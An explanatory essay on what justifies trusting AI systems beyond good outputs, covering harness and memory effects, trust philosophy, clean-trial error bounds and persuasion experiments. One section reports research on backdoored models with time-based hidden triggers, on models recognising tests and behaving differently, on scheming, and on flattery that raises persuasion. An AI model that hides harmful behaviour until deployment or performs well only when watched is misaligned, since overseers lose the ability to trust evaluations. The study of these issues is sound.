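# Grounds for Trusting AI Systems Beyond the Quality of Their Outputs

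## The parts of an AI system and what it means to trust one

A ground for trust in an AI system is a fact about the system, its history or its makers that gives someone a reason to rely on it. Most people use output quality. If past answers were correct, useful and well made, they expect the next one to be good too. Researchers have proposed other grounds, including evidence that the process behind the answers is reliable, records of what the system did, its stated reasoning and internal workings, and audits by outsiders. How much trust any of these grounds can justify depends on what the system consists of, and an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of much more than a trained network. Several parties shape each answer, and the person reading it sees only part of what they contributed.

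### One request, followed through

In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains how its products carry out tasks. It gives the example of an employee who comes back from a business trip, photographs the receipts and asks an assistant to file them.

The employee makes the request through an interface, in this case a desktop app, by typing a sentence and attaching the photos. They may already have chosen which tools the assistant can use. Software around the model then assembles a context, which is everything the model will process in one go. The context normally opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or developer. Here, these might include a rule never to submit an expense without confirmation. The software may then add memory, which is information kept from earlier sessions, such as the project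 code this employee usually charges. The employee's message follows.

The software now sends the context to the model, and the model returns text. The model stores nothing between calls, so it can use the first receipt while handling the fourth only if the software has put the first receipt back into the context. The returned text may be an answer or a tool call, which is a few lines in an agreed format that name a program and its inputs (submit this amount, under lodging). The model cannot run the program itself. The surrounding software reads the lines, checks them against the permissions in force, runs the program and adds the result to the context for the next call. In Anthropic's example, the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The context doesn't include the cap, so the next output is a request for the employee's permission to fetch the expense policy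 from the company's shared drive. The loop continues until the task is finished, the assistant needs the employee again or the software stops it. The app then displays the final text.

Control over these steps, and sight of them, divides in a typical product roughly as follows.

| Step | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The product builder designs it; the user supplies the request and some settings | All of it |
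| System prompt | The product builder | Usually nothing in the conversation, though some companies publish theirs |
| Retrieved memory | The product builder's software selects it; earlier sessions supply the content | Often the stored notes, less often which of them went into this context |
| Model call | The model developer trains the model; the product builder picks the version | The text that comes back, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning |
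| Tool call | The model's output requests it; the builder's software and the user's permissions allow or block it | Often a short activity line or a request for approval |
| Tool result | Whoever runs the tool, here the expense software's vendor and the employer | Often a summary, or nothing |
| Displayed answer | The model produces the text; the product builder formats and filters it | All of it |

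One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic is both model developer and product builder when it runs its own app, while a travel firm that rents the same model for its own assistant is only a product builder. Users see the beginning and end of the process best, but they also have some control in the middle. In Claude's apps, they can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or not run at all.

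People want more from a system than a correct result. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI interface, and asks how she can trust that the system did what it was supposed to do and nothing else. Receiving the new passport would show that the system had renewed it, but not whether her photograph had also gone somewhere other than the passport office.

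### Model, harness, configuration, update

The model is the trained network that turns a given context into a response. The harness, which engineers also call the scaffold, is the software around the model that builds the context, carries out the actions and decides when to stop. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under, and lists tools and environment separately. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses the wider sense and describes the harness as the layer between a model's output and any action in the world. It distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases the system works on) and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the system.

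A configuration is one exact combination of model version, harness version, system prompt, tools, memory and settings. An update is any change to a configuration, such as a new model, a reworded system prompt or an added tool. The product usually keeps its name after an update. Companies tend to announce new models but are much less likely to announce a changed sentence in the system prompt.

Liu therefore concludes that anyone assessing a deployed agent should assess its model and harness together. A strong model can do badly on long tasks if the harness fails to track what has already happened, and a weaker one can be more dependable in a harness that keeps good records and restricts destructive actions. Anthropic likewise holds that behaviour depends on all the layers together, and that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can expose a well-trained model to attack.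 Benchmarks that hold the task fixed and change the harness support this.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, uses her case to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. In software research, *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system and trustworthiness as whatever about the system justifies that reliance. On this account, trustworthiness depends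 on more than output quality. It also includes sound decisions along the way, clear accountability, and an honest account of the limits of the system's knowledge.

To rely on something is to expect it to keep performing as it should, and to act on that expectation. People rely on lamps and cars in this way. When a car fails to start, its owner is disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed or demand an apology. A patient whose doctor has been careless with her health may reasonably do both, because she expected the doctor to have her interests at heart as well as to be competent. Many philosophers therefore hold that trust is reliance plus an extra factor, though they disagree about what that factor is. According to Durán and Pozzi's survey, Karen Jones thinks it is the expectation that the trusted person will respond well to being counted on, while Katherine Hawley thinks it is the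 person's commitment to do something.

Both versions are hard to apply to AI, because goodwill requires motives and a commitment requires someone who can be blamed for breaking it. If software has neither, people can rely on it but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. One could drop the extra factor and treat trust as a calculation of how likely the system is to perform. Mark Ryan objects that this is just reliance, and prefers the term "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson worries that talk of trusting AI lets companies shift blame onto their software.

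Georg Starke and colleagues reply by attributing a minimal kind of agency to AI. They compare AI to a Berlin door key, which its owner cannot remove without locking the door, and which therefore helps enforce the rule that the door stays locked. The analogy gives them limited support, because a key can help enforce a rule without having obligations to anyone. Margit Sutrop instead places the trust in the human designers. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues reply that trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it, which is close to what people do when they stop checking an assistant's work.

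Weighing the evidence does not require settling this dispute, because all of these views include reliance, and relying on a system requires some reason to think it will perform. The views differ on who owes an explanation or an apology when it does not.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI, but their definition does not require the AI to have any. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract, meaning an explicit expectation such as "its diagnoses are correct" or "it does not discriminate by race". The person believes the model can keep to the contract and accepts being vulnerable if it does not, so trust requires a perceived risk.

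Their most useful addition is a causal test, which says that trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher can check this by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how well it works, for instance by handicapping it, and measuring their trust again. If the trust came from a polished interface, the two measurements will match. That trust was unwarranted even if the system worked well before the change and nobody was harmed.

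### Two older ways of sorting the grounds

Researchers studied the grounds for trusting machines long before chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed work on systems such as autopilots, navigation aids and industrial plants, and sorted people's grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance, which includes output quality, is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

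People also infer one basis for trust from another, for example by taking good performance as a sign of sound inner workings. Lee and See regard such inferences as a normal part of how trust forms, but add that trust resting on a single basis can be volatile. Much of the evidence for that comes from studies of trust between people, so applying it to software is an extrapolation. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is, since an operator may trust each function according to its strengths and adjust as those change, or may trust the machine as a whole. In the receipts case, specific trust would mean relying on the assistant to read the amounts while still checking the category it chose, and reassessing that trust after an update.

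Purpose carries over less easily from an autopilot to a general assistant. An autopilot has a fairly narrow job, so a pilot can tell when it is working outside its intended use. A general assistant has no such boundary, and questions about its purpose quickly become questions about the company behind it.

The other scheme, from Jacovi and colleagues, separates intrinsic from extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's observable reasoning: the user understands how the model actually reached its decision, and the process matches their idea of how such decisions should be made. A patient has this kind of trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on output quality is extrinsic. So is trust based on an expert's endorsement, even if the expert has examined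 the reasoning, because the person relying on the endorsement has not.

They describe extrinsic trust as ultimately trust in the evaluation scheme. Good results justify relying on a system in new cases only if those cases resemble the ones already tried and the measure of success captures what the user cares about. This applies equally to a benchmark with thousands of questions and to one person's months of satisfied use, which is also an evaluation, with a small and unusual sample and often nobody checking the answers.

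An average score can also hide what a user most needs to know, which is when to believe the model. Jacovi and colleagues compare two classifiers that are each right half the time. One guesses at random, while the other is right much more often on certain kinds of case, and an explanation reveals which kinds. Only the second gives its user a way to tell when it is likely to be right. On this view, trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell the cases it handles well from those it handles badly.

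The two schemes only partly overlap. Performance fits well under extrinsic trust, and process is close to intrinsic trust when the user can follow it. The second scheme leaves out purpose and treats trust in a developer as trust between people, by proxy. Computational reliabilism is the view that testing, sound method and expert scrutiny can justify relying on a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. It concerns process, but the trust it describes is not intrinsic.

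### What the trust is in

Someone who says "I trust Claude" could mean the model, the conversation in progress, the product or the company. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses a related question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for identifying the conversational partner with the thread. The model does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently from one context to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since successive turns may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip serves many conversations at once. A single model's run may not last the whole conversation, because some products switch between a standard model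 and a reasoning model partway through. The thread survives the switch because each run takes over the context from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin themselves prefer the run of a single model, arguing that its internal signals carry far more from word to word than the transcript does. Jonathan Birch rejects all the candidates and regards the lasting conversational partner as an illusion.

Even if the thread is the right answer to Chalmers's question, it is hard to trust on the basis of past results, because it began when the conversation did. Last month's good answers came from other threads, and they are evidence about this one only because the threads share a model, a harness, instructions and perhaps some stored memory. A track record is therefore best attributed to a configuration, which is also the candidate that users are least able to name or notice changing. The product is easy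 to name but keeps its name through updates. The company can make promises and answer for breaking them, but confidence in a company is different from evidence that a given configuration works.

Alglave suggests that for systems that act on a user's behalf, trust may come to depend less on the language model alone than on the architecture of the whole system. She sees some advantage in this because builders can use the handovers between components to limit what data passes through or run a check before anything takes effect. It also means trust in one party does not extend to the rest. An employee with good reason to think that Anthropic trains its models carefully may still know nothing about the expense vendor's software, whose result the model's next output depends on.

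## What good outputs show and what they leave open

Some outputs contain everything a reader needs to check them. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software does the checking because the number of steps makes it impractical by hand. The result is the same whether the proof came from a Fields medallist, a fraud or a language model, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore who wrote the proof.

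### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all produced by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

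A sign error doesn't make a manuscript look any worse. OpenAI had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for mathematics at this level in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

The Lean code also guarantees less than it seems to, because Lean checks the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the one announced in the paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. Lean has also had a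 soundness bug, a type of flaw that can cause it to accept an invalid proof. Xena therefore recommends a set of tests for AI-written Lean code, but as of November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning until the checker accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. Their objection does not cast doubt on the statement Lean accepted, but it means that the code passing the check does not show that the written argument is sound.

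Even with these qualifications, a Lean check greatly reduces what a reader has to take on trust. The reader has to trust a checker and a formal statement with its definitions, rather than a long argument by an unknown author, and a mathematician can compare the statement and definitions with the original problem. How the proof was produced no longer matters. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, but that omission has no bearing on whether a formalised theorem is true.

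Few of the tasks people give an assistant come with a checker like this. In Anthropic's receipts example, software can confirm that the amounts add up more easily than it can confirm that a dinner belongs under client entertainment. People check most answers by reading them.

### How people judge answers they cannot check

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well people do this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In most conditions the advisor was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for an assigned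 answer, true or false.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with participants, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded them. "Feedback" in the table below means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

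| Experiment | Feedback | Final question | Persuaded by an advisor that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | One the participant was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | The participant's most confident correct answer | 67% | – | 21% |
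| 3, conversations | No | The participant's most confident correct answer | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | A confident answer, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | A confident answer, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an advisor's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. In the second experiment, an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test, because the advisor had to argue participants out of a correct answer they held with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, the consistently wrong advisor persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate advisor, but the difference was not statistically significant.

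People placed this trust in the AI advisors before seeing any record of their performance. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of first-round disagreements, while human advisors won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high, and that people lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

Participants sometimes recognized bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. But doubting a claim did not make them trust the advisor less. How well they told true claims from false ones also depended on how sure they were of their own answer. Across the experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% sure, but only about one point when they were 50% sure. This is a problem because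 people mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Presentation mattered a good deal. In the third experiment, a single chat message stating the advisor's answer without discussion persuaded 17% of the participants who saw it, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The conversation's arguments and its manner both contributed to the difference, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In the transcripts, the odds of eventual agreement were about two and a half times as high when the advisor's opening message flattered the participant, and no other tactic in that message predicted success. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations and GPT-4.5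 in 40%, so this influence on trust can change with the model version while accuracy stays the same.

The percentages don't measure how often assistants mislead their users. These advisors were allowed to lie, whereas most of an ordinary assistant's errors are accidental. The participants had no financial stake in their answers, and in the first three experiments they were all undergraduates at one American university. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is better supported because it appeared twice, once with random assignment.

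### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose that someone does check every answer, perfectly, and finds no failures. How low must the failure rate be?

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one use, and assume that failures are independent of each other. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean run very lucky, and the usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

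(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. The 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean trials.

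A Bayesian calculation can also take into account what else people know about the system, by starting from a prior belief and updating it on the results. If the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the bound is about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the bound without a prior. A person who starts with good reason to expect a low failure rate gets a tighter bound, but the extra assurance comes from that reason and not from the trials. For rare failures, trust therefore has to depend heavily on grounds other than the trials.

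The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the checker catches every failure. If the 1,000 trials are 100 questions asked ten times each, they may carry little more information than 100 trials, and the bound rises towards 3%. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. That detection rate is plausible, since Jones and colleagues found that participants without feedback gave way to nearly half of the false claims they had initially disagreed with. The bound holds only for the tested configuration, on tasks like the ones in the test.

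### Different processes behind the same answers

An employer tests two systems that check hotel claims. One looks up the employer's nightly cap for the city, and the other flags any room over $250. They agree on all 1,000 past claims in the test, which come from cities where the cap is $250. Then an employee pays $320 a night in Zurich, where the cap is $400. The first system approves the claim and the second flags it. Testing another 10,000 claims from the original cities would not have revealed this difference.

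A system's outputs on any finite set of tests don't determine the process that produced them. For any system that passes the tests, one can describe another that gives identical answers on them and behaves in any way at all elsewhere.

One can fairly reply that most of these alternatives are contrived, and that every prediction from past experience faces the same problem. Bread has nourished people so far, and they keep eating it even though someone could invent a hypothesis on which it stops nourishing them tomorrow. Random sampling also helps. If the employer draws its 1,000 test claims at random from the claims it receives, the 3/n rule implies, at the same level of confidence, that the two systems disagree on at most about 0.3% of such claims.

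These replies work as long as future use resembles the sample and mistakes in rare cases do no more harm than other mistakes. They help less when use changes, as it did with the trip to Zurich. The $250 rule is also a plausible alternative, because it is simpler than looking up a cap and training that rewards only correct answers on the old claims would favour neither rule.

Sometimes a model is deliberately made to behave differently in tests than in later use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Price and colleagues on models with a hidden trigger tied to time. The trigger relies on language models' ability to detect when a text refers to events later than their training data. A model with this trigger behaves harmlessly in tests built from older material, but harmfully when given newer material. Until then, its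 outputs may look the same as those of a model without the trigger.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that can tell tests from real use creates a similar problem, even if no one planted a trigger. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term describes how a model's outputs respond to signs of a test and does not imply that the model is conscious.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on tasks such as changing another model's behaviour, with opportunities to sabotage the work unnoticed. A second model played the users and supplied the tool results, inside software that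 imitated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

In the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning. These mentions don't show that a model treated the scenario as a test, and in many of the transcripts the model went on to handle the task as real.

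The institute also asked the models directly which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. On ordinary coding tasks, most did no better than chance and the best reached 62%, so the simulation itself was fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios still stood out because the tasks were more sensitive than anything in the institute's own everyday coding, and more realistic software can't do much about that. Souly and colleagues argue, as a partial defence, that such a task would look just as suspicious if a company really assigned it, so the test might still predict what the model would do. They also concede that their method could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very unlikely to be caught.

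There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Baek and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic analysis of Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness led to more misbehaviour. Some of the model's good test results had evidently depended on those signals. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

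Many researchers interpret a difference between tested and untested behaviour as scheming, meaning that the model hides its real aims from its overseers. Baek and colleagues suggest instead that models produce what researchers seem to expect in order to please them. In their first experiment, models were told that they were in real use but still classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as evaluations. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, so misbehaviour in these supposedly real settings needs another explanation.

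They then examined which internal features were active in one model when it behaved differently under monitoring. Features related to ratings and scores changed the most between the monitored and unmonitored conditions, while features related to getting caught barely changed. The differences are small, though, and for average activation they are no larger than the statistical uncertainty. In another experiment, training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test, and the effect was clear in three of the four models.

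Baek and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out scheming. A careful schemer might distrust the cues, or give more weight to the statement that it was in real use. But which explanation is right affects how to read a test result. A scheming model will look safer in tests than it is, while a model performing for researchers may look worse because it misbehaves in ways ordinary users would never see. Either way, 1,000 clean trials bound how often the model fails when it appears to be under test, and the rate in real use could be different.

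### The case for relying on outputs anyway

Outputs are still worth examining despite these gaps. A well-documented, carefully audited process can still give wrong answers, and people find this out by comparing its answers with the truth. Philosophers who defend trust in opaque systems on the basis of their track record start from the same point. Outputs are also the most plentiful evidence users have, and often the only evidence. A single clear failure can refute a claim of perfect reliability, which no number of successes could prove.

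People also learn from outputs when they soon find out the correct answer. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four rounds, the accurate advisor's success rate in disagreements rose from 80% to 95%, and the inaccurate advisor's fell from 56% to 35%. In the third experiment, feedback cut the inaccurate advisor's success rate on the final question to 21%, which was not significantly above chance. People gave GPT-5 more credit for a good record than they gave human advisors.

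This calibration has limits. When participants in the first experiment were unsure of their own answer, the advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, although people in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Feedback in the experiments was also immediate and indisputable. A programmer gets similar feedback by running the code, but someone who takes advice on a diet or a career may wait years for a result, and many other causes will have contributed to it.

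Where prompt feedback doesn't exist, an organisation can sometimes create it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates whether its user trusts it more than the evidence warrants, and responds with warnings, explanations or corrections. In all six cases of over-trust where it corrected an answer, the gap between the estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness narrowed. But six cases are very few, and the estimate of trustworthiness came from an observer's judgements, not from measured accuracy. A simpler method is to check a random sample of answers against the truth. If an accountant reviews 300 randomly chosen expense claims that the assistant has filed and finds nothing wrong, the employer can put the error rate below about 1%. The review takes a few days of the accountant's time, and the result covers only errors that the accountant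 can spot.

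## How prompts, memory, tools and interfaces change what the same model does

An error rate that an employer measures by sampling claims holds only for the configuration that filed them. This limit matters more when changing a component other than the model has a large effect on the system's behaviour. Researchers can measure that effect by changing one component, holding everything else fixed and comparing the results.

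### One sentence of memory

Hagar (2026) ran such an experiment on memory in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. The models ran in TRACE, a testing framework Hagar built on an open-source harness. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one promoting a false or unsupported claim.

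Only a short note about the user, usually one sentence long, varied. The harness inserted it just before the question, in a message hidden from the user. Hagar wrote nine kinds of note and added a control condition with none. Repeating every combination ten times gave 3,000 trials. Each trial with a note was paired with one that had no note but presented the articles in the same order, so a consistent difference within pairs suggests that the note caused it.

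Hagar measured partisan balance using the first three articles an answer cited. The score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles. It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive change is a shift to the right.

| What the note said about the user | Measure | Average change | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points | +12 to +48 |
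| Likes a named centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points | +22 to +52 |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39 points | +18 to +54 |
| Identifies as a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | +0.07 to +0.24 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.14 to +0.03 |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Partisan balance | +0.123 | −0.07 to +0.22 |
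| The same | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | −6 to +30 |

All the average changes were statistically significant except the one for Democrats. The Republican note had about the same effect as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. Hagar suggests that the Democrat note had a smaller effect because the models' citations already leaned left without a note. Notes saying the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no significant effect, although those occupations lean strongly Democratic and Republican, respectively, in the United States.

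The average for misinformation describes none of the six models well. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of its answers without a note and in 54% with the distrust note. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 26% to 20%, which could be chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A citation is not necessarily an endorsement, since Hagar also counted answers that mentioned the article to criticise it. Most of the increase came from citations after the first three.

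One of the nine notes was a placebo: "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Averaged across the models, it had no detectable effect on any outcome, which suggests that the other notes mattered because of their content, not just because a note was present. Results for individual models were less consistent. Opus 5.5's citations moved to the right by 0.133 with the houseplant note, compared with 0.173 with the media distrust note. With six models and five outcomes, one or two such results should occur by chance, so the averages deserve more weight than any single model's results.

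Real products accumulate much longer memories, and their harnesses differ from TRACE, so the effects in ChatGPT or Claude's own app could be larger or smaller. Some users would welcome the publisher effect, since they expressed the preference. But a user who checks every citation and finds it accurate would not learn that the same question tends to bring up different sources without the stored note.

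### What the harness controls

Memory is one of several things a harness can change. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness formally as three procedures, C, U and T. At each step *t* the system is in a state *sₜ*, which includes the history so far, any files and plans, and the remaining budget. The harness then repeats this loop:

1. C builds the context from the state: *cₜ* = C(*sₜ*).
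2. The model produces a response *aₜ*, drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends only on *cₜ*.
3. U carries out the response, collects the result and updates the state to *sₜ₊₁*.
4. T decides whether to stop.

In the receipts example, C puts the hotel bill and the rule about confirmation into the context, U submits the expense, and T ends the task once the last receipt is in. Hagar's notes changed C but not U or T.

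Wang and colleagues also built a simple harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and tested it with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B. One mechanism summarises old history when the context fills up. Without it, Qwen's history outgrew the context limit in 67 of 72 runs on tasks that required working through hospital and insurance websites, and the model's average score on them fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. Removing the summaries made almost no difference on shorter calculation tasks.

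The second mechanism shows the model a written plan at every turn. When the researchers removed it, GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5 on the website tasks and lost almost all its successes. Qwen's score on these tasks did not change.

The third concerns how the model reaches its tools. Normally the context lists every tool, but in the altered version the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. Both models tended to find the right tool and then call it by its own name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on the calculation tasks, where it used three times as much text to reach the same score. The wording of a tool's description also matters. Hagar cites experiments in which models chose a tool more often when its description was longer or more flattering.

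### Dividing the credit between model and harness

These results make it tempting to ask how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Wang and colleagues answer with a standard statistical method, the analysis of variance. They run every model in every harness several times and write each run's average score as a sum:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average over all models, harnesses and runs. The model effect αₘ is a model's average over all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is a harness's average over all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the average for a model-harness pair minus the sum of μ, αₘ and βₕ. It is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The term ε is the result of one run minus the average for that pair.

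The shares are calculated by squaring each term and summing the squares over all runs. Because every model runs in every harness equally often, the effects of each kind sum to zero and the cross terms cancel. The total variation is then exactly the sum of four parts: model, harness, interaction and run-to-run variation.

A small made-up example shows why the interaction needs a term of its own.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
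|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Both models average 65 and so do both harnesses, so every α and β is zero. Each of the four scores differs from the overall average by 5, and all of that difference is interaction. Suppose someone wants to know whether the model or the harness is to blame for model A's 60 under harness 1. Changing either one raises the score to 70, but changing both brings it back to 60. The low score can't be blamed on the model or the harness alone, because it comes from the combination.

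If model B had scored 70 and 80 instead, the question would be easy to answer. Model B would score ten points higher than model A in either harness, harness 2 would add ten points to either model's score, and the interaction would be zero.

Real results can come close to the first pattern. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT 31. In PI, a much leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. Under the formula, the interaction accounts for about 66% of the variation in these four numbers, the model for 22% and the harness for 11%.

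Only one run of each task counted per combination, so these shares include some luck. Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could easily be luck, and GPT led in the other three harnesses that Li and colleagues tried with both models. Claude's drop from 36 to 19 is much less likely to be luck. The recorded runs suggest how such a mismatch between model and harness can arise. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT set its own limits on most of its commands, so it lost little without a default.

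Wang and colleagues had more data. They tested five open-weight models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks of four kinds, and ran everything three times. They measured the following shares.

| Source of variation | Clinical calculation | Finding facts in long records | Clinical data workflows | Hospital and insurance websites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
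| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The model mattered most on average, while the harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. On the data workflows, where systems rarely succeeded, chance accounted for slightly more of the variation than the model did.

These shares depend on which models are compared. Adding a very weak model would increase the share attributed to the model, even if the harnesses stayed the same. In Wang and colleagues' results on the long records, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness when all five models were included, but less for the three models in their main comparison.

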